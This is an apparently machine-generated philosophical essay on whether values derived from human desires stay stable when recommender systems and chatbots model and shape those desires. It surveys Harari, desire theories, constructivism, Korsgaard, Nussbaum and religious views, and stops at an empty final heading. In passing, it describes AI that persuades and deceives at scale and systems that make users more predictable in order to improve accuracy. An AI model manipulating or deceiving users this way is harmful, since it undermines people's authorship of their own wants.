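# Whether human-derived values stay stable when machines model and shape what people want

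## The question and the terms it needs

Many ethical views trace values to human beings. According to them, what is good or right depends on what people need, feel or want, or on what they would endorse after thinking it over, and not on a god's command or on moral facts that would hold even if nobody cared about anything. Elections, markets and the rules of medical consent all rest partly on the idea that we can find out what should happen by asking the people concerned or watching what they choose.

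Much of the work of asking people what they want and watching what they choose is now done with software. A recommender system, such as the program behind a video feed or an online shop's suggestions, selects and orders what a user sees from a large stock of items, usually by predicting what the user will click, watch or buy. Chatbots infer a user's tastes from conversation. Both can also change what people want, even if nobody intends it. Anyone who derives values from human wants therefore has to ask whether those values stay stable when a machine both models and changes those wants. The answer depends on what "stable" means, and on the differences between a few terms that are often used interchangeably in ordinary speech.

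### Desire, preference and value

In an invented case, Ana counts time with her friends among the best things in her life, and most weeks she cooks for three or four of them. The recommender in her phone's video app has detected that after eleven at night she stays for short clips of people restoring old furniture, and it now queues more of them. She often watches until one, and about twice a month she is too tired the next day to see anybody.

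A desire is a state of wanting something, whether or not the person approves of wanting it. At half past eleven Ana desires another clip, even while she wishes she had left the phone in another room. Philosophers disagree about what such a state consists in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its more careful version, a person desires something if she is ready to do whatever she believes is likely to bring it about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Some of Ana's scrolling may also happen without any desire to scroll, so a record of what she does doesn't by itself show what she desires.

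Other philosophers hold that to desire something is for it to appear good to you. If they are right, every desire contains a faint evaluation, and desire and value are less distinct than the definition above suggests. But they are still distinct. Graham Oddie, who defends a theory of this kind, allows that a person can, without incoherence, believe a course of action is best and have no desire to take it. At midnight, Ana is in roughly this position about going to sleep.

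A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another at a particular time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to an agent and compare one item with another. The time matters in Ana's case because at noon she prefers an early night to two hours of clips, but at midnight she prefers the clips. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. A recommender that ranks videos by watch time comes close to Samuelson's approach in practice, because it uses revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what a person does.

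A value is what a person, or an ethical view, treats as worth wanting or doing, and uses to judge desires. Friendship is a value for Ana because she judges her late-night desire to watch by it and disapproves of that desire, but never criticises her friendships for cutting into her viewing. A value need not be the stronger motive, and at midnight her desire to watch is stronger.

### Harari's argument

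The best-known argument that machines will unsettle human-derived values comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Homo Deus* appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016. A simplified version of the argument follows.

1. Liberal humanism made the feelings of individuals the final authority in ethics, markets and politics.
2. Feelings are biological computations, and nobody freely chooses them.
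3. An outside system with enough data and computing power could therefore know a person's feelings better than the person does.
4. Once such a system exists, authority moves from the person to the system.

The argument begins with history. Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, a talk on the book at the Carnegie Council, describes medieval Europeans who looked to God, scripture and priests to learn who should rule and how to live. In his account, humanism then moved the source of authority inside the person, so that voters' feelings decide who governs and customers' feelings decide whether a car is good. In ethics, if two men love each other, feel good about it and harm nobody, nothing is wrong with it, whatever the Bible or the pope may teach. Many humanists reject this portrait. Humanists UK's *Yuval Noah Harari and ‘liberal humanism’* gives reason, empathy and the consequences for other people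 a large part in deciding how to act. But the argument requires only that some people treat feelings as the final authority, and many do.

Harari bases the claim about computation on his reading of the life sciences. In the Nautilus interview *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he describes fear, anger and love as biochemical processes that an instrument could diagnose much as a doctor diagnoses flu, even in a man who sincerely denies that he is angry. The newsletter writer Torenberg, in *Dataism (and a new podcast, first episode w/ Marc Andreessen)*, quotes the book's summary of the argument, in which organisms are algorithms, genes and environment shape those algorithms, and it "follows" that an external algorithm could in theory know me much better than I can know myself.

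"Follows" is too strong, because even if Ana's feelings are computations, an outsider would still need access to their inputs and a way of working out the result at least as well as Ana, who has the advantage of being there when it happens. Harari supplies the missing material elsewhere, in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), as a forecast about technology: biological knowledge times computing power times data equals the ability to "hack" humans. His example in the Carnegie talk is an e-reader, which already records which pages a reader takes slowly and where she gives up. With a camera and face recognition, it could also register when she laughs or gets bored, and with sensors on her body, it could record her blood pressure at every sentence. Whether such systems predict people better than people predict themselves is an empirical question, and the answer may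 be different for predicting a next click than for predicting a choice of husband.

The remaining step, the move of authority, is the hardest part of the argument to pin down, because the claim could be sociological, that people will in fact defer to the system, or normative, that they *ought* to. Harari has a good case for some of the sociological claim. The system only has to beat the average human, not be perfect, and people who have sat in a traffic jam after overruling their map software soon stop overruling it. The normative claim doesn't follow from facts about biochemistry or data. It needs a further ethical premise, something like "whoever knows best what a person feels should decide for her", which one can accept or refuse. That premise seems fine for choosing a route to the station, since the traveller has already decided where to go, but much worse for decisions in which she is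 trying to settle what her goal should be.

Harari mostly stays on the sociological side. *The Rise of Data Religion* (Harari, 2016), a summary of his Cambridge lecture, attributes to "Dataists", not to Harari himself, the belief that enough biometric data and computing power would produce an algorithm that understands humans better than they do. Dataism is his name for a creed that gives the flow of data the place humanism gave human feeling. In an interview with The WorldPost, hosted on the magazine Noema's site, he says there is a good chance that the supreme authority of algorithms will be "just a myth" that people believe and act on anyway, and he declines to call dataism good. In the Nautilus conversation, he welcomes algorithms that drive cars but calls it a bad idea to let them decide what people study, whom they marry and how they vote. Harari doesn't defend the conclusion that human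 feelings have lost their moral standing, though a reader might take *Homo Deus* to have proved it.

The argument has another gap, even if we accept the premise about deferring to whoever knows best. In Luckbox's *A Future Without Free Will*, Harari grants that until now relying on feelings "made good practical sense". This treats feelings as an instrument for reaching good decisions, which a better instrument can replace. But on the humanist view he set out to undermine, feelings are what make a decision good in the first place. Reading them more accurately then changes who does the reading, but not the standard. *Humans Becoming Gods—or Chips in a Cosmic Computer?*, The Humanist's review of the book, holds that whatever science finds out about the brain, things can matter only through their effect on beings who feel. That may be too sweeping, but steps 2 and 3 do not refute it.

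### Two challenges in one

Predicting and manipulating what people want are distinct activities that threaten human-derived values in different ways, but Harari often mentions them together. At Davos, he said that a system that understands people better than they understand themselves "can predict our feelings and decisions, can manipulate our feelings and decisions". The Nautilus interview also mentions predicting choices and manipulating emotions in consecutive sentences.

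The knowledge challenge is that a machine can identify what you want more accurately than you can. If this is right, your own report no longer deserves special weight as evidence of what you want. The authorship challenge is that the machine helped cause you to want it. In that case the problem is with the want itself, even if it is reported accurately.

The authorship challenge does not depend on the knowledge challenge. If Ana's app had no model of her, it could still show every user the same clips in the same order and start the next one automatically. In January she had no interest in old furniture, but by June she looks forward to the clips about it from the afternoon on. The app helped to make her want them, even though it can predict nothing about her that it could not predict about any other user, and she can predict her own choices far better than it can. Conversely, a laboratory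 could run a forecasting program on a copy of Ana's phone records and never show her anything. The program might predict her evenings more accurately than she can without having caused any of her desires.

In practice, modelling what people want and shaping it tend to occur together, because knowing about people makes them easier to influence. Harari's own examples illustrate this. In the Nautilus interview, a propagandist learns that one person fears immigrants and a neighbour fears the people who oppose immigration, and sends each a different false story. The link is causal, but experiments are needed to measure its strength in real systems. It does not justify dismissing worries about influence whenever a system has a crude model of its users.

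Influence also makes it harder to tell whether a system knows what people want. If the app predicts that Ana will watch furniture clips tonight, and she does, it may have found out what she wanted, or six months of furniture clips may have made her want them. Accurate predictions do not distinguish between these explanations, and a system can improve its accuracy by making its users more predictable.

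The two challenges also call for different remedies. Ana could respond to the knowledge challenge by asking to see the app's data and finding out what the app had inferred about her. Harari similarly recommends redirecting surveillance to serve individuals, and meditating to get to know one's own biases. Self-knowledge is not enough to answer the authorship challenge, because Ana may know that she wants the clips, and how she came to want them, and still not know whether this want should count.

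Harari's treatment of authorship has a problem of its own. He holds that people are never free to choose their desires, since nature and culture shape those desires in ways no one can understand or control. If so, the feed is one more influence on Ana, like her parents and schoolfriends, and it is not obvious what she has lost. Harari's alarm about manipulation makes sense only if some ways of acquiring a desire leave it a person's own and others don't, and he does not say which ways do. This omission matters more now because his emphasis has shifted. The 2016 lecture was about algorithms that understand people. By January 2026, according to Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026), he was warning chiefly about AI that persuades and deceives at scale.

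### What "stable" can mean

A derived value can be stable in three senses. *Persistence* means the value keeps its content over time. *Coherence* means deriving values from a person's desires gives one consistent answer. *Authority* means there is still reason to let the value guide action because it is the person's own. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

A lack of persistence is the most harmless way for values to be unstable. Suppose Ana reflects on her life at forty and decides that she has had enough of big dinners and would rather spend her evenings singing in a choir. Her value has changed, but her desires are still consistent with one another, and the new value is as much hers as the old one was. Few people would call this a loss, so someone who wants human values to be stable must want more than persistence.

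Ana's preferences could be incoherent even if she had cared about her friends for twenty years and no machine had influenced what she wants. Suppose that one evening she would rather see friends than have an early night, because of the company; rather have an early night than watch clips, because of the rest; and rather watch clips than see friends, because it takes no effort. Each comparison makes sense by itself, since a different feature decides it, but together they form a circle, so no option satisfies the instruction "give Ana what she prefers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classic argument that such circles are irrational. A stamp collector with circular preferences among three stamps will pay ten cents for each swap, and after three swaps she owns the stamp she began with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that every swap is always worth some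 payment to her, which is disputable. Ana's noon and midnight preferences are a milder case, because each ranking is orderly and the conflict appears only when somebody tries to derive a single value from both.

Authority can fail without any visible sign. Suppose that for ten years a feed has screened out anything that might have made Ana reconsider how she spends her time, such as news of a friend who went to live alone and liked it, or an essay in praise of solitude. Her value has kept its content, and all her desires agree with it. Yet she holds it partly because a machine kept the alternatives from her, which gives her some reason to doubt whether it should guide her as her own, though how much is debatable. A survey that asked only whether her values had changed or conflicted would miss this.

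The knowledge challenge by itself affects little of this. A program that infers Ana's value more accurately than she does doesn't change the value or make it less hers; at most, it reveals an existing conflict. Influence can do damage in all three senses. The furniture clips might slowly crowd out her friends, or leave her with two sets of wants that no single value fits. Or they might change nothing observable but still leave her unsure whose wants she is acting on.

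## Humanist accounts of where values come from

How much this damage affects a person's values depends on how one derives those values from her. Humanists have proposed starting from different facts about people. Some start from what people need, others from what people want now or would want if they knew more, and Kantians from what anyone who deliberates has to accept. A feed can change some of these facts within months but can barely change others.

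### Need and interest, tested by experience

The American Humanist Association's *Humanism and Its Aspirations* (Humanist Manifesto III, 2003) says that ethical values derive from human need and interest and are tested by experience. A machine that shapes desires affects needs and interests differently. Ana needs the same amount of sleep however many furniture clips the app shows her. Her interests can mean what is good for her, such as sleep, or what she takes an interest in, such as the clips. The manifesto's phrase "human circumstances, interests, and concerns" seems to cover both senses, and the app can influence whatever she takes an interest in.

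The test of experience should catch bad values, because people live by a value for a while and revise it if it turns out badly. The association expects such revisions and doesn't promise that values will persist, since it holds that even carefully made ideals change as knowledge advances. But the test is informative only if the experience comes from outside the system people are worried about. Suppose Ana tries a month of evenings at home and enjoys them because the app gets better every week at choosing clips for her. She has tested the value honestly and it has passed, but she has learned little about how those evenings would feel without the app, or in three years' time, when her friends have stopped ringing.

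Humanists UK would object to giving Ana's enjoyment so much weight. Harari sums up humanist ethics as "if it feels good, do it", and the organisation replies that this leaves out how everybody else feels. It similarly disputes his account of politics and markets. Voters can be wrong about their own interests, which is why a democracy needs education. Customers may choose cheap meat from badly kept animals, but that does not settle whether anyone should sell it, and the organisation would restrict choices that do serious harm. If this is what humanists believe, a feed that makes cheap meat more tempting changes how much people want it, which is only one moral consideration, and does not reduce the animals' suffering.

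Harari didn't invent his version, though. The Pluralism Project's *secular humanism* gives a definition close to his, the belief that ultimate values "reside within the human individual". The manifesto also gives no rule for cases where need and interest conflict, as they do for Ana at midnight. Philosophers have tried to explain more exactly how values derive from human needs and interests.

### Whatever anyone wants

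Thomas Hobbes gave the simplest account in *Leviathan* (1651), where he held that people call "good" whatever they desire and "evil" whatever they are averse to, and that nothing is good or evil apart from the person who uses the word. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry developed this idea into a full theory in *General Theory of Value* (1926). For Perry, a thing has value when somebody takes an interest in it, and "interest" covers any attitude for or against something.

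This view, which philosophers call subjectivism, derives values directly from present desires. If a machine changes a desire, the value changes with it, and the theory gives no grounds for calling the new value worse than the old one. The clips had no value for Ana in January, but they have some by June. On Perry's version, the app has even created value by causing an interest and then satisfying it, and an app that did the same to a million people would have created much more. Ana can object only that the new desire interferes with others she still has, such as her desire to see her friends, and she loses that objection if the app weakens those desires too.

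A subjectivist can accept all this and point out that fashion and advertising have always produced wants. But the simple view has a problem even without machines. A thirsty man who mistakes a bottle of weedkiller for lemonade wants to drink what is in the bottle, but drinking it would not be good for him. Any plausible derivation of values from desires has to allow for such mistakes.

### What a better-informed self would want

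Many desire theorists therefore start from idealised desires, meaning what a person would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly, and at the moments when they bear on her desire. Brandt's rational desires are those that would survive this process. If Ana pictured the next day's exhaustion every time she reached for her phone, her wish for one more clip might well fade.

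Railton's *Moral realism* (1986) defended a naturalistic theory in which facts about what is valuable can help explain what people believe and do. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a Metapsychology review of his collected essays, quotes the theory's central thought experiment. In it, an actual person, A, is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full factual information, and complete and vivid knowledge of himself, and so becomes A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, a fully informed Ana would have no use for an alarm that tells her to go to bed, but she would want the actual Ana to want one. In Railton's own example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the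 actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) gave the most general form of the idea, that values are all and only the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, a second-order desire, and took the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Of the questions he raises about this definition, the most important here may be who "we" are. If "we" means all of humanity, an app that changes only Ana leaves the values unchanged, while an app that changes nearly everybody changes them.

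One technical way to block that result is to define values by the dispositions people *actually* have now. Later changes would then alter the people and leave the values fixed. Lewis considered this and thought it made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. He seems to have been right, because people who had lived through the change would also use the word "actually" to refer to their own dispositions.

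### Ana and her twin

We can see what idealisation does to a desire that a machine has altered by comparing Ana with an imagined twin, Bea, who has the same desires in January. Ana then installs the video app and Bea doesn't. By June, Ana would rather spend a free evening sanding a chair alone in a rented workshop than cook for her friends, while Bea would still rather cook.

As a simplification, suppose the sisters rank evenings by two features, company and craft. Each sister scores an evening by multiplying the amount of each feature by a weight for how much she cares about it, then adding the results. An evening with friends offers 8 units of company and 1 of craft, and one in the workshop offers 2 of company and 7 of craft. Bea gives company a weight of 0.7 and craft 0.3, as Ana did in January, so Bea scores the evening with friends 5.9 and the workshop evening 3.5.

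The app may have worked by changing what Ana believes. In many of the clips, people say that friends only call when they want something, and Ana now thinks an evening with her friends offers 2 units of company rather than 8. Her weights are still the same as Bea's, but the evening now scores 1.7, less than the workshop. With full information, Ana would know how her friends really feel about her, her estimate would return to 8, and the sisters would agree again.

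The app may instead have changed Ana's weights. She has no false beliefs about her friends, but she now gives company a weight of 0.3 and craft 0.7, so the friends score 3.1 and the workshop scores 5.5. Full information would not change these figures, because they contain no error. Ana can know exactly what her friends feel, what a life of sanding chairs is like, and how the app picked its clips, and still care more about craft. Her informed self would want her to go to the workshop, while Bea's would want Bea to go to the kitchen.

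Information might still bring the sisters' values together in this case, but less reliably. Bea has never sanded a chair. If her informed self imagines the work vividly enough, she may come to love it as Ana does, in which case the app only got Ana there sooner. Or Ana may vividly recall ten years of dinners and find that company matters to her again. Neither outcome is guaranteed, and the result may depend on which memories or prospects come first. Real people don't give fixed weights to the things they value, and what they care about can shift as they learn more.

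Learning about the app's influence doesn't settle the matter either. Bea, with her January attitudes, would be dismayed to find that she loved a craft because software had kept her watching. But the app may also have made Ana more relaxed about such influence, in which case her informed self would learn the whole story and not mind.

### The argument that idealised desires inherit the shaping

The twins illustrate a general argument against using idealisation as a filter for machine influence.

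1. An idealised desire is what a person would want if she started from her present desires, learned the relevant facts and reasoned well.
2. Facts and good reasoning remove desires that rest on mistakes, but they need not remove desires that rest on none.
3. A machine can change what a person desires without leading her into any mistake.
4. So some desires that a machine has shaped survive idealisation, and so does their effect on the values derived from them.

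Let *D* be the January desires, *m*(*D*) those desires after the machine changed them, and *I* the process of idealising. Idealising removes the machine's influence only if *I*(*m*(*D*)) = *I*(*D*), meaning that both sets of desires lead to the same result. There is good reason to expect this when the machine's change consists of false beliefs, but anyone who expects it when the change consists of new weights has to explain why.

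Brandt offered a partial explanation. He thought that vivid facts act on desires causally, much as a conditioned response dies out when nothing reinforces it. He also listed ways desires go wrong, including artificial arousal, in which a person picks up from parents or advertising a desire that contact with the real thing would never have produced. A longing for a brand of perfume, built up by pictures of beautiful people on yachts, might not outlast a month of wearing it. So step 2 understates what information can do, at least against hype. Information does less in Ana's case, because her pleasure in the chairs is real and contact with them strengthens her desire. Brandt's definition also counts a desire as rational if it is too deep-seated for the treatment to change.

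A follower of Railton can reply that the informed adviser considers many facts besides a person's desires. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because he is dehydrated, and a machine that doubled his craving for milk would not change that. This is a good reply for health, money and safety. It fails where the relevant facts are about what a person finds satisfying, because the machine has changed those facts. By June, for example, Ana may in fact be happier in the workshop.

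One could also reject step 1 and idealise the January Ana, but then one has to justify starting there rather than with the Ana of five years earlier, before she met the friends she now cooks for. The theorist needs a reason to treat the app as a distortion and the friends as part of a normal life. Full information doesn't provide one, since both influences are among the facts. Anyone who wants an AI system to act on humanity's idealised wishes, as in the proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition, has to choose a starting point too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and have to create themselves actively, often here and now. That may be honest advice for Ana, but it doesn't free her from the app, because she will create herself with the attitudes she has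 in June.

Some critics doubt that subjectivists are entitled to idealise desires. We check a thermometer because the temperature doesn't depend on the reading. But if desires *make* things valuable, there is nothing independent for them to get right, and so no obvious reason to correct them. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. Idealisation that only stops people from drinking weedkiller is easy to justify on a subjectivist view, since the man wanted lemonade all along, but it can't undo a change of weights. Idealisation that removes bad influences could undo one, but it needs a standard for bad influence, and the theory was supposed to derive its standards from desires.

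### What follows from everything a person values

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, starts from the fact that values have contingent origins. Her view is a form of constructivism, on which normative truths depend on the standpoint of agents who reason about what to do, rather than being independent facts. Street (2010) characterises constructivism by this practical standpoint in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* On Schwartz and Velasco's (2019) exact formulation, "S ought to do X" is true if S's set of evaluative attitudes entails that S does X.

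On this account, what a person has reason to do follows from everything she values, together with the ordinary facts. This allows for mistakes that Hobbes's view cannot account for. If the app has given Ana a taste for cancelling dinners at the last minute, but she still values being reliable, being kind to her friends and keeping her word, then the taste conflicts with her other values and she has reason to resist it. Her other values outweigh a small change like this. But if a machine changed enough of her attitudes in the same direction, her new values would fit together as well as the old ones did, and the conclusions that followed from them would be just as true for her.

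Street accepts a harsher version of this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) discusses her example of an ideally coherent Caligula, who values making others suffer as much as possible. On her view he has reasons to torture people, because nothing in practical reasoning as such obliges him to value humanity. It is hard to see how an account that accepts Caligula's values as a source of reasons could reject Ana's, even if an app had thoroughly remade them.

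She argues that a commitment is no weaker for being contingent. Love is contingent, since anyone might have met somebody else, but noticing this doesn't release people who love each other. The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that love's power to move us is different from its authority. His objection seems stronger when someone has designed the circumstances that produced the commitment. Still, a Humean such as Street can reply that every starting point has a cause. Maclure, who defends a related view, traces human values to evolutionary pressures and a shared history, neither of which anyone consented to.

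Critics have objected more strongly to how her account handles change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they complain that it cannot explain moral improvement, or how people learn what is good for them. In the twins' case, Ana's January attitudes entail cooking and her June attitudes entail the workshop, but the account gives her little basis for judging whether the change was progress. James Lenman, whose constructivism is also broadly Humean, adds that people who deliberate have to integrate their commitments over time, and that they justify those commitments in deliberation with others. This would at least constrain Ana in June, since she would have to reconcile her new love of solitude with the promises she made in spring, and explain it to Bea.

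The Humean picture may also leave out part of what a machine can change. Walden worries that constructivists divide a person into practical reason as such and particular evaluative attitudes, such as a preference for Darjeeling in the afternoon, and that some elements of moral psychology fit neither category. Perhaps what a person notices and what she can readily imagine are among them. A feed could change these for years before an inventory of her values showed any difference.

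### What anyone who deliberates must value

Kantians reject step 2 of the inheritance argument because they hold that good reasoning rules out some ends, whatever a person wants. Korsgaard (2024), in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, begins with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. It seems to the person deliberating that she is something over and above her desires and chooses among them, though from the outside it may look as if the strongest desire wins. She needs a principle to choose by, one that expresses how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this self-conception her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have a jumble of these identities, such as friend, citizen and member of a religion.

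On this account, a desire becomes a reason if the person can will, as a law for someone with her identity, that she act on it. If she can't, she has an obligation to refuse it. As a friend, Ana cannot will a law of cancelling on people whenever the next clip looks good. Korsgaard borrows a distinction between power and authority from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler. People often fail to do what they have concluded they should do, but the conclusion keeps its authority over them. Ana's desire to keep watching clips at midnight overpowers her without having any authority over her.

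On the account so far, though, a machine could change what passes the test by changing the person's identity. If Ana comes to think of herself as a craftswoman first and a friend second, she may endorse things she used to reject. A person can even take herself to be the slave of her passions, and then each passing desire counts as a reason for her. Korsgaard grants that there is "still an element of relativism in the system", and the history she gives shows how far it can go. People who thought in terms of sin identified with their souls in the eyes of God, while those who thought in terms of dishonour identified with their reputations in a small social world. The modern idea of moral wrongness goes with an identity that consists in one's relation to humanity.

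She responds that one identity is not optional. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, people confer value on their ends when they choose them for reasons, and in doing so they treat their own capacity for rational choice, which Kantians call humanity, as a source of value. They must therefore value that capacity in themselves and, to be consistent, in everyone else. A Mafioso may be devoted to his family, but he cannot justify his conduct by principles that hold for all. She concludes that "Enlightenment morality is true" in a passage from the lectures reprinted by Philosophy News.

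If the argument works, no feed can change its conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't depend on what anybody desires. Even if a feed changed everything Ana wanted, she would still owe respect to herself and to others as people who choose. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, argues that a group of agents cannot coherently adopt principles that undermine the agency of some of its members, and she derives prohibitions on coercion and deception from this. By this reasoning, if the app's designers deceived Ana, they wronged her, even if she is now delighted with the result.

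But the argument leaves much of Ana's life unprotected. Kantians let people act on any desire that stands up to reflection, and cooking and sanding chairs are both permissible, so the shaped desire decides how she spends her evening. Some critics also reply that the condition of a thing's value need not be valuable itself, just as oxygen is a condition of every good dinner but no part of what makes the dinner good. Others think the argument assumes, without saying so, that the value of humanity is an independent fact. Korsgaard answers that certain principles are constitutive of agency, so someone who flouts them fails to be an agent, just as a house that gives no shelter fails to be a house. Caligula is the test case, because if he really is coherent, as Street maintains, the argument fails.

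### What a human life requires

Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach avoids the inheritance argument by rejecting its starting point. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she asks what people are actually able to do and to be. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, imagination and thought, practical reason, affiliation with others, and play, that everyone should have up to some threshold, because a life without them falls short of human dignity. She starts from a picture of human life in which people fall ill, need one another and make plans, and arrives at a list of what governments owe each person, whether or not that person asks for it. Nussbaum was partly responding to the problem of adaptive preferences, in which people with few options often stop wanting more.

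Affiliation stays on Nussbaum's list even if the app makes Ana lose interest in her friends. Nussbaum's concern is whether Ana could still see them. A capability is an opportunity, such as the opportunity to eat, which someone who is fasting has and someone who is starving lacks. As long as Ana's friends live nearby and would be glad to hear from her, she has the capability and chooses not to use it, so Nussbaum has no objection to the app on that ground. If her friends have withdrawn into their own feeds, Ana has lost the opportunity, even if she is content. An app that weakened her ability to form and revise a plan would also damage a capability on the list.

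Shaping can still affect how the list is justified. Nussbaum bases it on considered judgements about what a dignified human life includes, which she hopes people from different traditions can share, and she gives informed desires a supporting role. One person's feed won't change those shared judgements, but systems that shaped the judgements of whole populations for a generation might change which list those populations could agree on. The list's protection also has a drawback, because if nobody has tampered with Ana's desires, she can fairly ask why a philosopher's list should count for more than what she wants.

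### From most to least exposed

Simple subjectivism is the most vulnerable of these accounts to machines that shape desires, because it holds that desires directly determine values. Street's constructivism is the next most vulnerable. It checks a desire against the person's other values, but a machine can change those too, and the check fails once enough of them have changed.

Ideal-adviser theories are somewhat better protected than Street's account. Both can remove false beliefs, but ideal-adviser theories also rely on vivid experience to weaken desires that inference would not change. This advantage is small, and it may disappear if a machine changes what a person basically cares about. Lewis's version is safer than Brandt's or Railton's if "we" covers all of humanity, because a machine would then have to change a great many people.

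The account in Humanist Manifesto III is moderately exposed to machine influence compared with the others. A recommendation feed can't change most human needs, and the welfare of other people and animals doesn't change because one user's tastes do. But a feed can change people's interests and the experience that is supposed to test them. Nussbaum's account is less exposed because a change in a person's desires doesn't alter what the list of capabilities entitles that person to. Only a change in the shared judgements behind the list, or in human life itself, would do that.

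Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity is the least exposed of these accounts to machines that shape what people want. It needs only that a person deliberates, so a machine could defeat it only by stopping that person from deliberating. This holds only if the argument succeeds. If a Caligula who values torturing others can be fully coherent, the argument fails, and Korsgaard's account is left with practical identities, which a recommendation feed can reshape. Her account would then be about as exposed as Street's.

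## Non-humanist and relational accounts of where values come from

The humanist accounts all derive value from facts about people, such as what they need, what they want or how they deliberate, and machines can change many of these facts. Other views place the source of value in God, moral facts, nature or a community. If one of these views is right, an app that changes what someone wants doesn't by itself change what is valuable.

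Whether that makes values safer depends on the difference between a value's source and people's access to it. The source is whatever makes something valuable, and access is how people find out that it is. On Hobbes's view the two nearly coincide, because the clips are good for Ana if she wants them, and she usually knows what she wants. On most of the views below, the two are separate, so people could be misled about what is valuable without any change in its source, just as altering every map of a mountain would mislead climbers without changing its height.

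### What God commands

Theological voluntarism, or divine command theory, is the view that God's will determines what people morally have to do. Much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) is about the American philosopher Robert Adams, who applies the view only to obligations. Adams holds that things are good because they resemble God, and that acts are obligatory because a loving God commands them. He argues that obligation is social. It may be good for Ana to visit a lonely neighbour, for example, but she *has* to go only if someone entitled to demand it does so. Defenders add that a God who loves everyone would make demands with the impartiality that people expect of morality but rarely achieve themselves.

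The main objection goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. If God has no reasons for his commands, morality is arbitrary, and cruelty would have been a duty had he commanded it. If he has reasons, they seem to explain morality without the commands. Adams can answer that God commands what is loving and just, and that love and justice are good independently of any command. This avoids arbitrariness, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who explains goodness without commands may wonder why obligation needs them.

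If the theory is true, no feed can change the source of values. God still commands Ana to keep her promises after she has come to prefer furniture clips. The command binds her because of who gave it, whether or not her desires are still her own. Catholic teaching gives human worth a similar protection. Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), begins with humanity as God's creation. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes his claim that a person's dignity does not depend on abilities, wealth or "the right or wrong choices made". Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical* quotes another passage, which calls this dignity a gift from God that "precedes and exceeds" the person. On this view, Ana's worth would not diminish even if she spent every night of her life on the app.

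People's access to God's commands is less secure. Adams thinks his theory has an advantage here, because a God who created people could make sure they grasp what he requires. But whole societies have defended slavery with a clear conscience, often citing scripture. If God allows errors of that size, he may also allow a machine to cause them. Religions also disagree about what God has commanded, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* lists as the pluralism objection. A believer who asks a chatbot which interpretation of a text is right relies on the chatbot for part of her access to God's commands, even though the text and its author have not changed.

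### Natural law

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas explained in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947) how people could lose sight of a moral law whose first principles never change. He held that reason can recognise what is good for human beings from their natural inclinations. The first precept is to do and pursue good and to avoid evil. More specific precepts follow from the inclinations to stay alive, raise children, seek the truth and live with others.

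In Aquinas's account, natural law rests on human inclinations, but reason has to direct all of them. He makes this point in reply to the objection that there can't be one law for all because some people incline to pleasure and others to honours. The same reply applies to machines that change people's inclinations. If a machine gives someone a craving for clips, that craving adds nothing to the law, however natural it has come to feel.

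Aquinas thinks that people can lose some of their knowledge of natural law, but not its most general principles. Passion can stop someone who knows a principle from applying it to a particular case, which is a fair description of Ana at midnight. People can lose the more detailed precepts through "evil persuasions" or corrupt customs, and his example is Julius Caesar's report that the Germans did not think theft was wrong. A chatbot's skillful argument for a bad conclusion would be an evil persuasion in his sense, and a feed on which everyone cancels on their friends could establish a corrupt custom.

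The general principles that nobody can lose are too general to be much use. Ana can't work out whether to cancel dinner from "pursue good and avoid evil". The detailed precepts have exceptions. Aquinas says people should return what they hold in trust, but not if, for example, the owner wants it back to fight against their country. So if Ana disagrees with a rule that everybody around her accepts, she may have met an exception or the app may have misled her, and she can't use the general principles to work out which.

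Critics object that what people are inclined to do doesn't settle what they ought to do, and that the theory needs some way of telling natural inclinations from corrupt ones. Aquinas classed same-sex intercourse as a crime against nature, and many readers now suspect that the customs of his time affected his judgment of what was natural. The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), answers the first criticism by treating goods such as knowledge and friendship as self-evident, so nobody has to infer them from facts about inclination. This removes the logical problem, but self-evidence depends on how things strike a person who understands them, and a machine might change what seems obvious to her.

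### Moral facts that depend on nobody's attitudes

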